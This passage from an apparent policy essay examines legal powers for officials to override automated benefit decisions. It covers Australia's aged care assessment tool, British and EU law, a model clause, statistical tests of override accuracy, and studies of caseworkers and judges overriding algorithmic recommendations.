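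The wording of the power can affect how closely a court reviews its use. If a delegate may act when she "is satisfied that" a decision is wrong, a court will usually consider whether she could reasonably have reached that view. If she may act only when the decision "is" wrong, a court may decide for itself whether it was, and undo the substitution if it disagrees with her. Most drafters will prefer "is satisfied that" for a clinical question.

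### Initiative, time, date of effect and review

A clause can let officers act when someone applies, on their own initiative, or both. If they can act only on an application, people who are too ill or confused to apply, such as Donna, will miss out. If officers can act on their own initiative but have no duty to consider a request, a claimant who writes to the agency may never get a reply. OPC raised this question in 2025 and suggested that drafters also consider a time limit.

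A short time limit lets people rely on the result and stops old cases from piling up, but it shuts out anyone who learns of a mistake late. Setting different limits for different types of error reduces this conflict. An agency's own mistake can justify reopening a case after several years. A disagreement about whether a woman needed level 4 or level 5 becomes very hard to settle once her health has changed, and a new assessment would then serve her better.

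The date of effect can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the software sets a woman's level on 1 February, a delegate raises it on 1 August, and the higher level is worth $10,000 more a year. She gains about $5,000 more if the change applies from February rather than August. With a pension, the agency can pay the arrears. Home care is harder to backdate because the agency can't go back and provide care that was missed. If she is still waiting for a package, it is more useful to backdate her place in the queue.

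Both the 2025 note and its replacement, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), tell agencies to work out whether a substituted decision is open to merits review. The simplest way to preserve review rights is to treat the substituted decision as made under the same section as the one it replaces. If it is instead made under a new section, and the drafter forgets to add that section to the Act's list of reviewable decisions, a claimant could have fewer rights after an officer intervenes than before.

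Drafters should also address the reviewer's powers. Suppose a delegate moves Donna from level 1 to level 3, and she asks a tribunal for level 5. If only the delegate can depart from the prescribed method, the tribunal may have to apply that method and return her to level 1.

### Provisions already in force

Under Australian social security law, the Secretary can override a computer's decision using a general review power rather than a special clause. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 treats the computer's decision as the Secretary's own, and section 126 lets the Secretary review decisions under the social security law, with or without an application, if there is sufficient reason. The Secretary may affirm or vary the decision, or set it aside and substitute a new one. Because the Secretary can delegate these powers, an officer fairly close to the claimant may be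 able to replace a computer's decision. A favourable change generally takes effect from the same date as the original decision if the person asks for review within 13 weeks of receiving notice, or from the date of the request if they ask later.

In veterans' law, the Military Rehabilitation and Compensation Act 2004 allows computers to make decisions and lets the responsible authority substitute its own if it is satisfied that the computer's decision is incorrect. Aged care law gives the System Governor a similar power over incorrect automated decisions. Neither power is limited to more favourable substitutions, unlike the power in section 495B of the Migration Act.

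These clauses are clear about who can act, but the word "incorrect" makes them narrow. In aged care, the department's notes describe human delegates as making the classification decisions. If that is right, the clause on computer decisions may not apply to classifications, even though the software determines every one.

Britain also uses general powers. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 (*Use of computers*) allows computers to make decisions under a list of benefit laws. It makes an officer responsible only for running the computer, and a contractor can fill that role for decisions that contractors are allowed to make. The section does not require anyone to look at the individual case or give anyone the power to replace the result.

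That power comes from sections 9 and 10, which apply equally to decisions by officers and by computers. Revision under section 9 corrects a decision from the start. A claimant normally has a month to ask for a revision on any ground, and the Secretary of State can also revise on their own initiative. After that, regulations allow revision only in specified circumstances, such as official error. Supersession under section 10 replaces a decision from a later date, usually because something has changed.

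Suppose a woman's disability benefit starts on 1 March at too low a rate because the software did not count her need for help at night. She asks for a revision on 20 March, and the higher rate applies from 1 March. If she had first needed help at night in June and reported the change then, the department would supersede the award instead, and the new rate would generally run from June. She can appeal against a superseding decision, and a revision restarts the time limit for appealing against the original decision.

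The British scheme distinguishes decisions that were wrong when made from those that have become wrong since, and gives each kind a sensible date of effect. Australian drafters could copy this. But sections 9 and 10 do not guarantee that a human will make the new decision. The laws listed in *Use of computers* include the chapter containing those sections, so a computer may revise or supersede a computer's decision. The sections also do not let an officer ignore the rules of entitlement, so someone in Donna's position in Britain would still need a rule that left some room for judgement.

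### Drafting guidance and a possible federal standard

When OPC revised its guidance in March 2026, it removed the paragraph on the expected power of substitution. OPC now says that provisions on automated decisions should contain transparency requirements and safeguards, and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements and safeguards. The revised note still discusses "provisions allowing substitution", so the government may not have abandoned the idea. But the note no longer specifies who should hold the power or what finding they should make.

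The Attorney-General's Department may be planning to answer those questions in its framework for automated decisions. OPC said in 2025 that the framework would be an Act containing standard provisions, which other laws could apply to their own automated systems. Claimants in different programmes would have similar protections, and agencies would no longer each write their own clause.

The independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework and a monitoring body but had implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Her private member's bill would require a single federal framework, including notice to people affected and a human power to override computer decisions (Kate Chaney, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*, 2026).

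A common standard could settle who decides, how long they have and what rights of review follow. It could not by itself let officers change a result that a programme's rules treat as correct by definition. If the standard Act allowed officers to replace "incorrect" decisions, but the aged care rules still defined the correct level as the one the software calculates, Donna would stay on level 1. Each programme's own law therefore has to set out when an officer may depart from its formula.

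### The 2026 override bill

The opposition, the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which addresses that problem. Its lead sponsor, Anne Ruston, told the Senate that the Bill would restore assessors' discretion to override or adjust the IAT's result where, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. Notices would have to explain how the assessor used the algorithm and what part professional judgement played. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a new assessment.

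According to the explanatory memorandum, quoted in Hansard, the assessor "retains authority to record an assessment outcome based on their professional judgment". The bill would therefore turn the IAT's result into a recommendation. For new cases this avoids the problem of spent powers, because the assessor acts before any decision has legal effect. The drafters would still need to ensure that the delegate, who then makes the decision, can adopt the assessor's outcome.

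For people already assessed, a new assessment is slower than a substitution. If the department carries out about 200,000 assessments a year, roughly 130,000 people would have qualified by the time of the Senate vote. If one in ten of them asked for a new assessment, assessors would have to repeat 13,000 interviews, including many in which the answers were right and only the level was in dispute. A delegate with a power of substitution could decide those cases from the file.

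Accounts of the bill differ on whether assessors could lower a result. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a power for cases where the IAT has under-identified someone's needs or priority. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) refers to "inaccurate" results, which could be too low or too high. Nita Green, speaking for the government in the Senate, said that under the bill neither the tool nor any other requirement in the Rules could limit an assessor's discretion. Neither her wording nor Ruston's rules out reductions. The bill therefore appears to permit changes in both directions, but confirming this would require the full text of the clause, which none of these accounts quotes.

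Green objected to the breadth of the discretion. She said that under the old system, which gave assessors a great deal of freedom, 20 to 25 per cent of packages approved nationally in 2024–25 were at level 4, then the highest level, but the figure reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens replied that people in one place may simply have more complex needs. Either explanation is possible, and neither senator compared people of similar age and health across jurisdictions, which would be necessary to choose between them. Still, differences in need would have to be large to explain the whole gap, and its size is a good reason to make assessors state a finding before they depart from the tool.

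The department also estimated that the bill would lengthen waiting times by about five months, at significant cost. Allman-Payne took the cost as support for her view that the government had designed the tool to save money. The estimate implies that the department expected assessors to raise many more results than they lowered. It doesn't show whether those increases would have been mistakes or corrections.

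Green offered to legislate for escalation to the System Governor instead. The System Governor already has a power over incorrect decisions. The legislation would add a finding that the IAT had not fully captured a person's complex circumstances, so a result could qualify for adjustment even if it fully complied with the Rules.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 20 on 2 July 2026, but AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reported that Labor has enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives. iTnews noted later that month that the House had yet to pass it. The Greens' *Labor humiliation* reports that the Senate later voted to scrap the automated assessments altogether. That vote evidently did not restore the override, because Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reported that the Ombudsman was still calling for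 a change in the law in October. A parliamentary committee was making the same request when Cedar News covered its report on 26 November, so the bill had evidently not become law by then.

### European and British duties of human intervention

European law already requires human intervention in some automated decisions, and people who want an override often cite it. These duties are weaker than they sound, particularly for public benefits.

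Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. But a benefits agency will normally rely on a law that authorises the automation. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Article 22 does not list human intervention among those measures, although the GDPR's non-binding preamble does.

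In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 harder to avoid by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency could not avoid the article by having officials sign whatever level the software proposed. But the article does not require front-line officers to have a power to substitute, specify the finding they must make, or require their decisions to be accurate.

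The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. If such a decision has significant effects, the organisation must inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply even when a law authorises the decision, so the British rule is firmer than the European one on this point. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would affect many disability benefits, but a law can still authorise these decisions on grounds of substantial public interest.

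Under section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a person subject to an automated decision authorised by law could ask the organisation to reconsider it or to make a new decision not based solely on automated processing. The replacement omits these options and requires human intervention without specifying what the human must be able to do. An official who checks that the software applied a binding formula correctly, and then leaves the result alone, has arguably intervened.

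Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an override. It covers high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to give those people the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply to benefit systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them until 2 December 2027.

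Article 14 is mainly a rule about how to build a system. An override button would not give an officer the legal power to grant a different benefit if national law still tied entitlement to the software's score. On the department's reading, the Australian Rules tie Donna's level to the IAT's result in this way, so a button alone would not help her. The AI Act also generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple payment formula would fall outside Article 14 even if it were badly drafted.

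### A model clause

In a clause for Australian home care, "delegate" could mean an official with qualifications that the Rules specify, and "automated decision" could include any decision for which the law prescribes a computer's result.

1. A delegate may set aside an automated decision about a person's access to home support, level of funding or priority, and make a substituted decision.
2. The delegate may do so only if satisfied, on evidence about that person, that the automated decision is not the correct or preferable one in view of the person's needs and circumstances.
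3. The delegate may reach that view, and choose a different outcome, even though the prescribed method gives the automated result. The delegate must consider how the person's needs compare with those of other people who receive the proposed outcome.
4. The delegate may act on their own initiative, or at the request of the person, their supporter or the assessor. The delegate must decide a request within 14 days, and silence after that time counts as a refusal.
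5. The delegate may substitute a decision within 12 months after the person receives notice of the automated decision, or later if an error by the agency affected the result.
6. A more favourable substituted decision takes effect from the same date as the automated decision, including for the person's place in any queue.
7. A delegate may not make a less favourable decision under this section.
8. A substituted decision, or a refusal to make one, is open to merits review as if it were the original decision. The reviewer has the same powers as the delegate.
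9. A computer may not exercise this power.

The second and third paragraphs would allow a delegate to help Donna even if the software had followed every rule. The comparison with other people is there because of Green's objection. It makes the delegate explain why Donna belongs at level 5, not just why she would benefit from more care, and it gives a reviewer something to check.

The department says that its delegates make the classifications. The definition of "automated decision" makes the clause apply whether or not that is correct. A delegate can also use the clause before the agency sends a notice, so that nobody has to receive a level the delegate already thinks is wrong.

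The 14-day limit is based on a judgement about workload, and an agency could reasonably choose 21 days. It matters more that the delegate has to answer and that a failure to answer counts as a refusal, because otherwise someone could wait indefinitely without a decision to take to review. After a year, the person's needs have often changed enough that a new assessment is the better option, except where the agency made the mistake.

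The ban on less favourable decisions is the most debatable part, since some automated results will be too generous and this clause leaves them in place. A separate provision should deal with them, because taking care away requires stronger grounds and more notice than the clause provides. Putting both powers in one section would also give claimants a reason not to ask for a second look. Allman-Payne told the Senate about an older couple who were too frightened of the algorithm to ask for an assessment, and people like them are unlikely to ask for a second look if they might lose the care they have.

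## Testing whether substituted decisions are at least as accurate

The model clause would let a delegate move Donna from level 1 to level 5, but it does not ensure that delegates who use it will be right more often than the software. A rule that substituted decisions must be at least as accurate as automated ones can apply to each case or to all overrides together. An agency needs to apply it both ways, because each catches failures that the other misses.

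### One case and many cases

In an individual case, the rule requires the officer to have evidence at least as good as the software's and to apply the same law. Donna's delegate would have the answers that went into the IAT, plus whatever the hospital had learned about her. An officer who had only a phone call from a worried son would have less evidence than the software used, and should find out more before replacing its result. The officer must not use a more generous test of entitlement than the one Parliament chose, but may depart from the software's formula if the law allows it, as the model clause does.

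A tribunal can enforce this reading because the file shows what the officer relied on and which test she applied. But an officer can have excellent evidence and still give it the wrong weight, and officers with similar training may all make the same mistake. If hospital reports tend to describe people at their worst, for example, a hundred officers could each rely on such a report, satisfy the single-case rule, and set a level too high for someone about to recover.

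Across cases, the rule means that overrides must not add more errors than they remove. Testing this would expose the hundred delegates' mistake and help an agency decide whether to keep, narrow or withdraw the power to override. It cannot show whether Donna's own level is right, and she could not win an appeal by proving that delegates do worse than the software on average. It is also a poor way to judge individual officers, because most will rarely override. An officer whose overrides are right 60 per cent of the time still has about a one-in-six chance of getting six or more out of ten wrong.

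The law should therefore make the officer responsible for the single-case rule and the head of the agency responsible for the results across cases.

### The more-than-half condition

Some decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether a person is eligible for home support. An officer who overrides a wrong answer makes it right, and an officer who overrides a right answer makes it wrong. If officers override *n* decisions, of which *w* were wrong, they remove *w* errors and add *n* − *w*. The number of correct decisions changes by

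*w* − (*n* − *w*) = 2*w* − *n*

An override is right only when the automated decision it replaces was wrong, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of the decisions they replace were wrong. If exactly half were wrong, accuracy stays the same.

The net accuracy change is 2*w* − *n* divided by the total number of decisions. For example, suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 9,200 (92 per cent) are right, and officers override 600.

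| | 360 of the 600 were wrong | 270 of the 600 were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 360 | 270 |
| Errors introduced | 240 | 330 |
| Net accuracy change | +1.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Correct decisions afterwards | 9,320 | 9,140 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 93.2% | 91.4% |

More than half is a demanding standard when the software is usually right. If the officers had picked their 600 cases at random, the software would have been wrong in only about 48 of them, and accuracy would have dropped to 87 per cent. Officers therefore have to be good at finding the software's errors, a different skill from deciding an ordinary case well. In the first column they override 45 per cent of the wrong decisions (360 of 800) but only 2.6 per cent of the right ones (240 of 9,200).

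The same officers could reduce accuracy if the software improved. Suppose the agency repairs its rules so that the system gets 97 per cent of decisions right, and officers still override 45 per cent of the wrong decisions and 2.6 per cent of the right ones. In 10,000 decisions, they correct 135 errors and introduce about 253, so accuracy falls to 95.8 per cent. This happens because there are fewer errors to correct, even though the officers' judgement is no worse. An agency should therefore repeat the test after any major change to the software.

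Officers can achieve a good net accuracy change while missing most errors. In the first column, they leave 440 wrong decisions unchanged. Officers who never override a decision also pass the test, because their net change is zero, even if automation bias is why they never override. The measure also counts every error equally, although wrongly refusing care and wrongly granting it do different amounts of harm.

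### Why the 92 per cent average misleads

Officers overrode 600 of the software's 10,000 decisions and were right in 360 of those cases, or 60 per cent. The software was right in the other 240, or 40 per cent, so the officers did better by 20 percentage points. The software's overall accuracy of 92 per cent is not a fair comparison, because officers chose to override decisions that looked wrong to them. The software was right in 8,960 of the 9,400 decisions they left unchanged, or 95.3 per cent.

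If the agency required officers to be right in 92 per cent of their overrides, it would end a practice that removes 120 more errors than it adds.

An agency has to examine the decisions that officers actually replaced, because average accuracy can also make officers look better than they are. An agency might find that its officers get 94 per cent of a random set of files right, compared with 92 per cent for the software. This would show that overrides improve accuracy if officers overrode every result they disagreed with and no others. In practice, they may override mostly for claimants who complain loudly, and the software may have been right about most of those people.

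### When one wrong level replaces another

Home care funding has eight levels, so an officer who overrides a wrong level can replace it with another wrong one. Overriding a right level always introduces an error. The share of exactly right levels can therefore fall even if more than half of the replaced levels were wrong.

An agency should therefore compare decisions with the reference decision, which is the best available estimate of the correct answer for each case. It should measure the share of decisions that match exactly and the average distance, which is the average number of levels between the decision and the reference level in either direction. In this invented example, officers have overridden the software's result for five people.

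| Person | Reference level | Software's level | Officer's level | Software's distance | Officer's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average distance | | | | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Exact matches | | | | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The officers' decisions are closer to the reference level on average but match it less often. The officers are one level off for everyone except E. The software is exactly right for B and D, one level off for E, and more than one level off for A and C.

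For home care, the average distance should normally count for more. A was four levels short and is now one short, which probably matters more to her than one extra level matters to B or D. Qualified reviewers sometimes differ by a level, so a one-level difference is weak evidence of a mistake. But B and D are each receiving money that could have gone to someone in the queue, so the agency should report both figures. If the two figures lead to different conclusions, the agency can recalculate the distances in dollars, because the levels are not evenly spaced. Based on the figures in Hindustan Times, the largest step between neighbouring levels is worth nearly four times as much as the smallest.

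An average that lets high and low errors cancel would be misleading. The officers put A and C one level too low and B and D one level too high, so their average error would be zero, although they misclassified four of the five people. Such an average is still useful for detecting bias. The software's results are 1.4 levels too low on average, which is the sort of pattern critics suspect in the IAT.

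The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists priority categories, the allocation of places to individuals and the order of allocation among its automated decisions, as well as funding levels. The agency should test each decision separately, because a person can have the right funding level but the wrong place in the queue. The more-than-half condition applies directly to a finding that someone is ineligible, because that is a yes-or-no decision.

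### Obtaining reference decisions

These calculations all require someone to decide what the right answers were. An agency can have qualified reviewers decide a random sample of cases again, with the full file but without knowing what the software or the officer decided.

The sample should include both overridden and untouched cases. The untouched cases show how many errors officers missed, although the net change in accuracy depends only on the overridden ones, because nobody changed the others. Including untouched cases also means that reviewers cannot assume an officer thought something was wrong with every file they open.

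Before the reviewers see a file, someone must remove the software's result and the officer's result and reasons. They should also remove anything dated after the original decision, because a reviewer who knows that a man broke his hip in March will find it hard not to think he needed more help in February.

Two reviewers should decide each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The agency should report how often the first two agreed, but the raw percentage can overstate their consistency because some agreement is due to chance. If each reviewer finds 80 per cent of people eligible, they would agree in 68 per cent of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree in 90 per cent, their agreement covers 22 of the 32 percentage points possible above chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.69. For funding levels, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when the reviewers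 choose levels close to each other.

The exercise still has value when reviewers agree poorly. Suppose reviewers get 10 per cent of yes-or-no cases wrong at random. If 60 per cent of the overridden decisions were truly wrong, the reviewers will judge about 58 per cent to be wrong (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Random mistakes pull the figure towards half, so they understate how much overrides help or harm, but in a large enough sample they will not make a harmful practice look helpful.

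A bias that reviewers share with officers is more dangerous. If both believe that anyone with dementia needs at least level 5, the reviewers will approve the officers' mistakes. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing reviewers from more than one profession and from outside the organisations whose officers it is testing.

The file can also be slanted. The assessor who thought the result was too low may have written most of the notes, and a blind reviewer who reads a persuasive account will tend to agree with it. For some of the sample, a second assessor should interview the person again within a few weeks, without seeing the earlier answers. This is expensive, and a few people's health will have changed. But the software and a reviewer who only reads the file both depend on the first assessor's answers, so neither can reveal errors in them.

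### How many cases to review

In a random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error for a share *p* in *m* cases is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*)

If reviewers find that 60 per cent of the sampled overrides replaced a wrong decision, the sample size determines how confident the agency can be that the true share is above half.

| Overridden cases reviewed | Margin of error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
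| 50 | ±13.6 points | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | ±4.8 points | 55% to 65% |

Fifty cases are too few, because the overrides could easily be doing harm. Two hundred are enough here. With 600 overrides among 10,000 decisions, a share between 53 and 67 per cent implies a net accuracy change of between about +0.4 and +2.0 points. (The true margins are somewhat smaller when the sample is a large part of the 600.)

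The closer the share is to half, the more cases the agency needs. It would need about 380 to distinguish 55 per cent from half, and about 2,400 to distinguish 52 per cent, which may be more than officers override in a year. An agency with a share this close to half has at least learned that overrides make little difference to accuracy, and can decide on other grounds, such as cost or how long people wait.

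The agency has to sample overridden and untouched cases separately, because a random draw of 600 files from the 10,000 would include only about 36 overrides. If it draws 200 overridden and 400 untouched files, it must then weight the results. The software would be right in about 80 of the 200 and 381 of the 400. Adding these together gives an accuracy of 77 per cent, which is far too low because overrides are a third of the sample but only 6 per cent of all decisions. Weighting 40 per cent by 0.06 and 95.3 per cent by 0.94 gives the correct figure, 92 per cent.

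An agency can run this test before officers have any power to override. For the IAT, delegates could record the level they would have chosen, and why, whenever they disagreed with the software. The software's level would still stand. Once the department had a few hundred of these proposals, reviewers could decide the same cases blind, and Parliament would know whether delegates were likely to make decisions more accurate before it gave them the power. However, delegates may be less careful when their answers don't affect the outcome. Some people would also be on a level that their delegate believed was wrong, so the trial should not delay escalating urgent cases.

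### Why appeals cannot replace a random sample

Appeal results are a less reliable test than blind reviews, although an agency already has them and would have to pay for the reviews. People rarely appeal against a result that is too generous, which is the selection problem described earlier. This also distorts comparisons between kinds of override, because an override that wrongly favours the claimant is less likely to be appealed than one that wrongly goes against them.

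Suppose officers raise 300 people's levels and lower another 300, and are wrong half the time in each group. Of the 150 people whose levels they wrongly lower, 60 appeal and win. None of the 150 whose levels they wrongly raise appeal. A manager who relied on the appeal record would see 60 mistakes in lowering levels and none in raising them, and would conclude that officers are excellent at raising levels and poor at lowering them, although they are equally unreliable at both. Officers would soon learn that they can avoid criticism by always raising the level.

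Appeal outcomes also come too late. In a statement in The Mallee (2026), federal MP Anne Webster said that older people requested 414 reviews of their IAT assessments between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026, and that the department resolved two of them in that time. On these figures, a department relying on review outcomes would have had two results to learn from after nearly three months.

Webster said that the later total of around 800 challenges showed "a systemic failure". The total does show that many people were unhappy and that the department was slow to answer them, but, like the other review figures, it does not show how often the tool is wrong. Aged Care Insite reports that the provider body Ageing Australia says it has about 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These do not show the error rate either, because providers notice clients who have too little funding to pay for the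 care they need, and have little reason to collect examples of people who received too much.

These cases are still worth reading closely. If 40 of the 150 involve people who live alone with dementia, reviewers can take a larger random sample of such people to see whether the problem is widespread.

### Accurate to what?

Testing whether substituted decisions are at least as accurate assumes that each case has a right answer. Reviewers need to know whether to ask what the rules give the person or what the person needs, because the two can differ.

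The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports concern that assessors cannot override the IAT even when its results are "egregiously incorrect or inappropriate". Incorrect and inappropriate results are separate problems. A result is legally correct if it follows from the true facts and the law, and appropriate if it provides about as much support as the person needs. If the algorithm applies section 81-10 faithfully, Donna's level 1 could be legally correct and still be far too little for her.

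Software can also fail the legal test. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that the framework cancelled jobseekers' payments without the oversight that the law required. An officer would have been legally right to set aside any of those cancellations, whatever the jobseeker had done, though a person who then considered the circumstances properly might lawfully have cancelled some of the payments again.

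Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the IAT to Robodebt. The comparison is fair as a complaint that assessors cannot act on what they see. It is misleading about accuracy, because Robodebt's income averaging had no basis in law, whereas the main criticism of the IAT is that it assesses need inaccurately even when it works as the government intended.

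Legal correctness is the easier of the two to test. Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review* reports that, after the compliance framework failed, the employment department released an independent review of whether the rules coded into its system could be traced back to law and policy. This kind of check covers every case the code handles, and reviewers don't need to meet any claimants. They can also calculate a sample of results by hand from the written rules and compare them with the software's. To do this for the IAT, they would need the equations behind the compounding factors, but the Rules leave those equations out.

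It is much harder to establish whether a decision fits a person's needs. According to Hindustan Times, the best method is to assess a large number of people to see what care they need, then check whether the services they receive lead to good outcomes. The IAT relies on expert estimates instead. Reference decisions about need also rest on expert opinion. If the reviewers think like the experts whose estimates went into the algorithm, they will tend to reach the same decisions as the algorithm, and this agreement will not show that the decisions are right.

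Outcomes could provide an independent check on accuracy, but simply comparing them across levels would be misleading. People at level 7 go into hospital more often than people at level 2 because they are sicker, so the comparison could make level 7 look harmful. If the software sorts people by a score with fixed cut-offs, researchers could instead compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, who would have nearly the same needs but different funding. If those just below had many more falls and hospital stays over the following year, that would be good evidence that the lower level is too low for people near the line. It would be little help in judging decisions about people far from any cut-off, or about those with rare combinations of needs, where an officer's judgement matters most.

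### Which standard an officer may use

An officer with the power to replace a decision may always use legal correctness as her standard. She may use fit to need only if the law lets her choose between outcomes. If it does not, an officer who gives Donna level 5 because Donna plainly needs it has made an unlawful decision, which the agency may later undo.

Australian aged care law favours legal correctness. According to a guide from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the System Governor must take reasonable steps to ensure that an automated program takes only valid actions under the Act. A level can be valid but not meet the person's needs. The Ombudsman's two proposed grounds for substitution, clinical inappropriateness and best interests, both concern need, so Parliament would have to change the law before delegates could act on them. The model clause would do this by making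 the person's needs part of the legal test.

Reviewers must judge overrides by the standard the officers were allowed to use. If the law lets officers depart from the formula to meet a person's needs, but reviewers treat the formula's result as the right answer, they will count every such departure as an error, even when it was correct. If the law binds officers to the formula but reviewers judge by need, they will count unlawfully generous decisions as accurate.

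Reviewers can best avoid both mistakes by recording, for each case, both the result that the prescribed method gives on the true facts and the level the person needs. Suppose they do this for 400 randomly chosen IAT results and find that 396 (99 per cent) follow the rules but only 340 (85 per cent) fit the person's needs. At least 56 people then have a level that is legally correct but does not fit their needs. Officers who can replace only "incorrect" decisions could help at most four of the 400. To help the others, the government would have to change the rules or let officers also replace decisions that do not fit the person's needs, and the reviewers' notes on those 56 cases would help it choose.

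## What studies show about human overrides

Researchers have studied human overrides mainly in employment services and child protection. In almost all of these settings, the software recommends an outcome and a person decides, so the evidence is about overriding recommendations. None of it covers officers who replace a benefit decision that is already in force.

### Swedish caseworkers and a job-prospects score

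In the working paper *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) examined 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service made about people who lost their jobs in 2022. The sample excludes people under 25 and those who went to local offices, who generally had poorer prospects.

The service's software uses 26 facts, such as a person's age, education, work history and local unemployment rate, to score how likely they are to find work within six months. It recommends that people with high scores look for work alone and that others join a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. A caseworker then holds a remote meeting with the person and decides. Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases, but this average hides a large difference:

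| The software recommended | People | Caseworkers did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for work alone | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| A programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

Caseworkers turned down 53.7 per cent of the software's recommendations for help. They still put more people on programmes than the software would have (12.6 per cent, against 9 per cent), because they also placed some of the much larger group for whom it had not recommended help. The 53.7 per cent figure probably overstates deliberate refusals. For some people, Rambjer had to infer the caseworker's choice from whether the person started a programme within three months, so someone who waited four months for a place would count as an override.

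### Outcomes that exist for only some people

If a caseworker sends a woman on a course that the software did not recommend and she finds work five months later, the agency cannot tell whether the course helped. Without it, she might have found work in two months, or not at all. Economists call this the selective labels problem: the outcome needed to judge a decision is known for only some people. The same problem affects most benefits. For example, an agency that refuses a man home care cannot observe how he would have managed with it.

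To get around this, Rambjer used a method from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The method works only if cases reach officers more or less at random. Swedish jobseekers book a time slot and cannot choose their caseworker, so each caseworker sees much the same mix of people. But some caseworkers leave 71 per cent of jobseekers to look for work alone, and others leave as many as 97 per cent.

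Suppose that when caseworkers leave 80 per cent of people alone, 60 per cent of those left alone find work, and when caseworkers leave 90 per cent alone, 58 per cent do. Extending the line to 100 per cent gives 56 per cent, an estimate of the share who would find work if nobody went on a programme. Rambjer repeated this calculation for people above each score to estimate how the software's choices would have turned out. She could then compare that estimate with the results of caseworkers who left the same share of people alone. The estimate is reliable only if the line keeps the same shape beyond the caseworker who leaves the largest share of people alone.

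An officer who sorts jobseekers well will leave alone those who would find work anyway. The people the software would have left alone were 1.8 percentage points more likely to find full-time work within six months than a randomly chosen group would have been. The people the caseworkers left alone were only 0.5 points more likely to do so. (One sentence in the paper puts the caseworkers below chance, but its results table and the other two gaps imply that they were slightly above it.) Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the software.

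The agency put the software's accuracy at 68 per cent, against 57 per cent for random classification, and updated the software in April 2023 because it performed poorly. The agency had also weakened it with a rule that raised the score people needed to be left alone the longer they were unemployed. Without that rule, the software's advantage over chance would have been 1 point larger, at 2.8 points. That loss was nearly as large as the 1.3 points lost when caseworkers overrode the software, and the agency could have reversed it with a single change.

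Angelova and her co-authors found much the same thing among bail judges. About 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have overreacted less to striking events.

An agency that wants to let only officers like that 10 per cent override decisions should select them using one set of cases and then check the selection on another, because some officers will do well on the first set by luck.

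### Worse forecasts or different aims

Swedish caseworkers may have been trying to do something different from what the software does. The employment service wants to help people with the worst prospects and to get as many people as possible into work, and these aims can conflict. A course might do little for a man who has been out of work for years but help a woman with middling prospects a lot. A caseworker who sends the woman on the course departs from the software's ranking but may be making the better decision.

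Jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker who overrides often did not end up in work more often than others, which suggests that caseworkers were not good at deciding when to override. Compared with never overriding, overriding at the average rate reduced full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the reduction was smaller, and Rambjer could not distinguish it from zero.

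People on a course have less time to look for work, which could explain some of the early gap, but Rambjer attributes most of it to which people the caseworkers chose rather than how many. So the overrides did a small amount of harm, perhaps temporary, and there is no sign that they increased employment.

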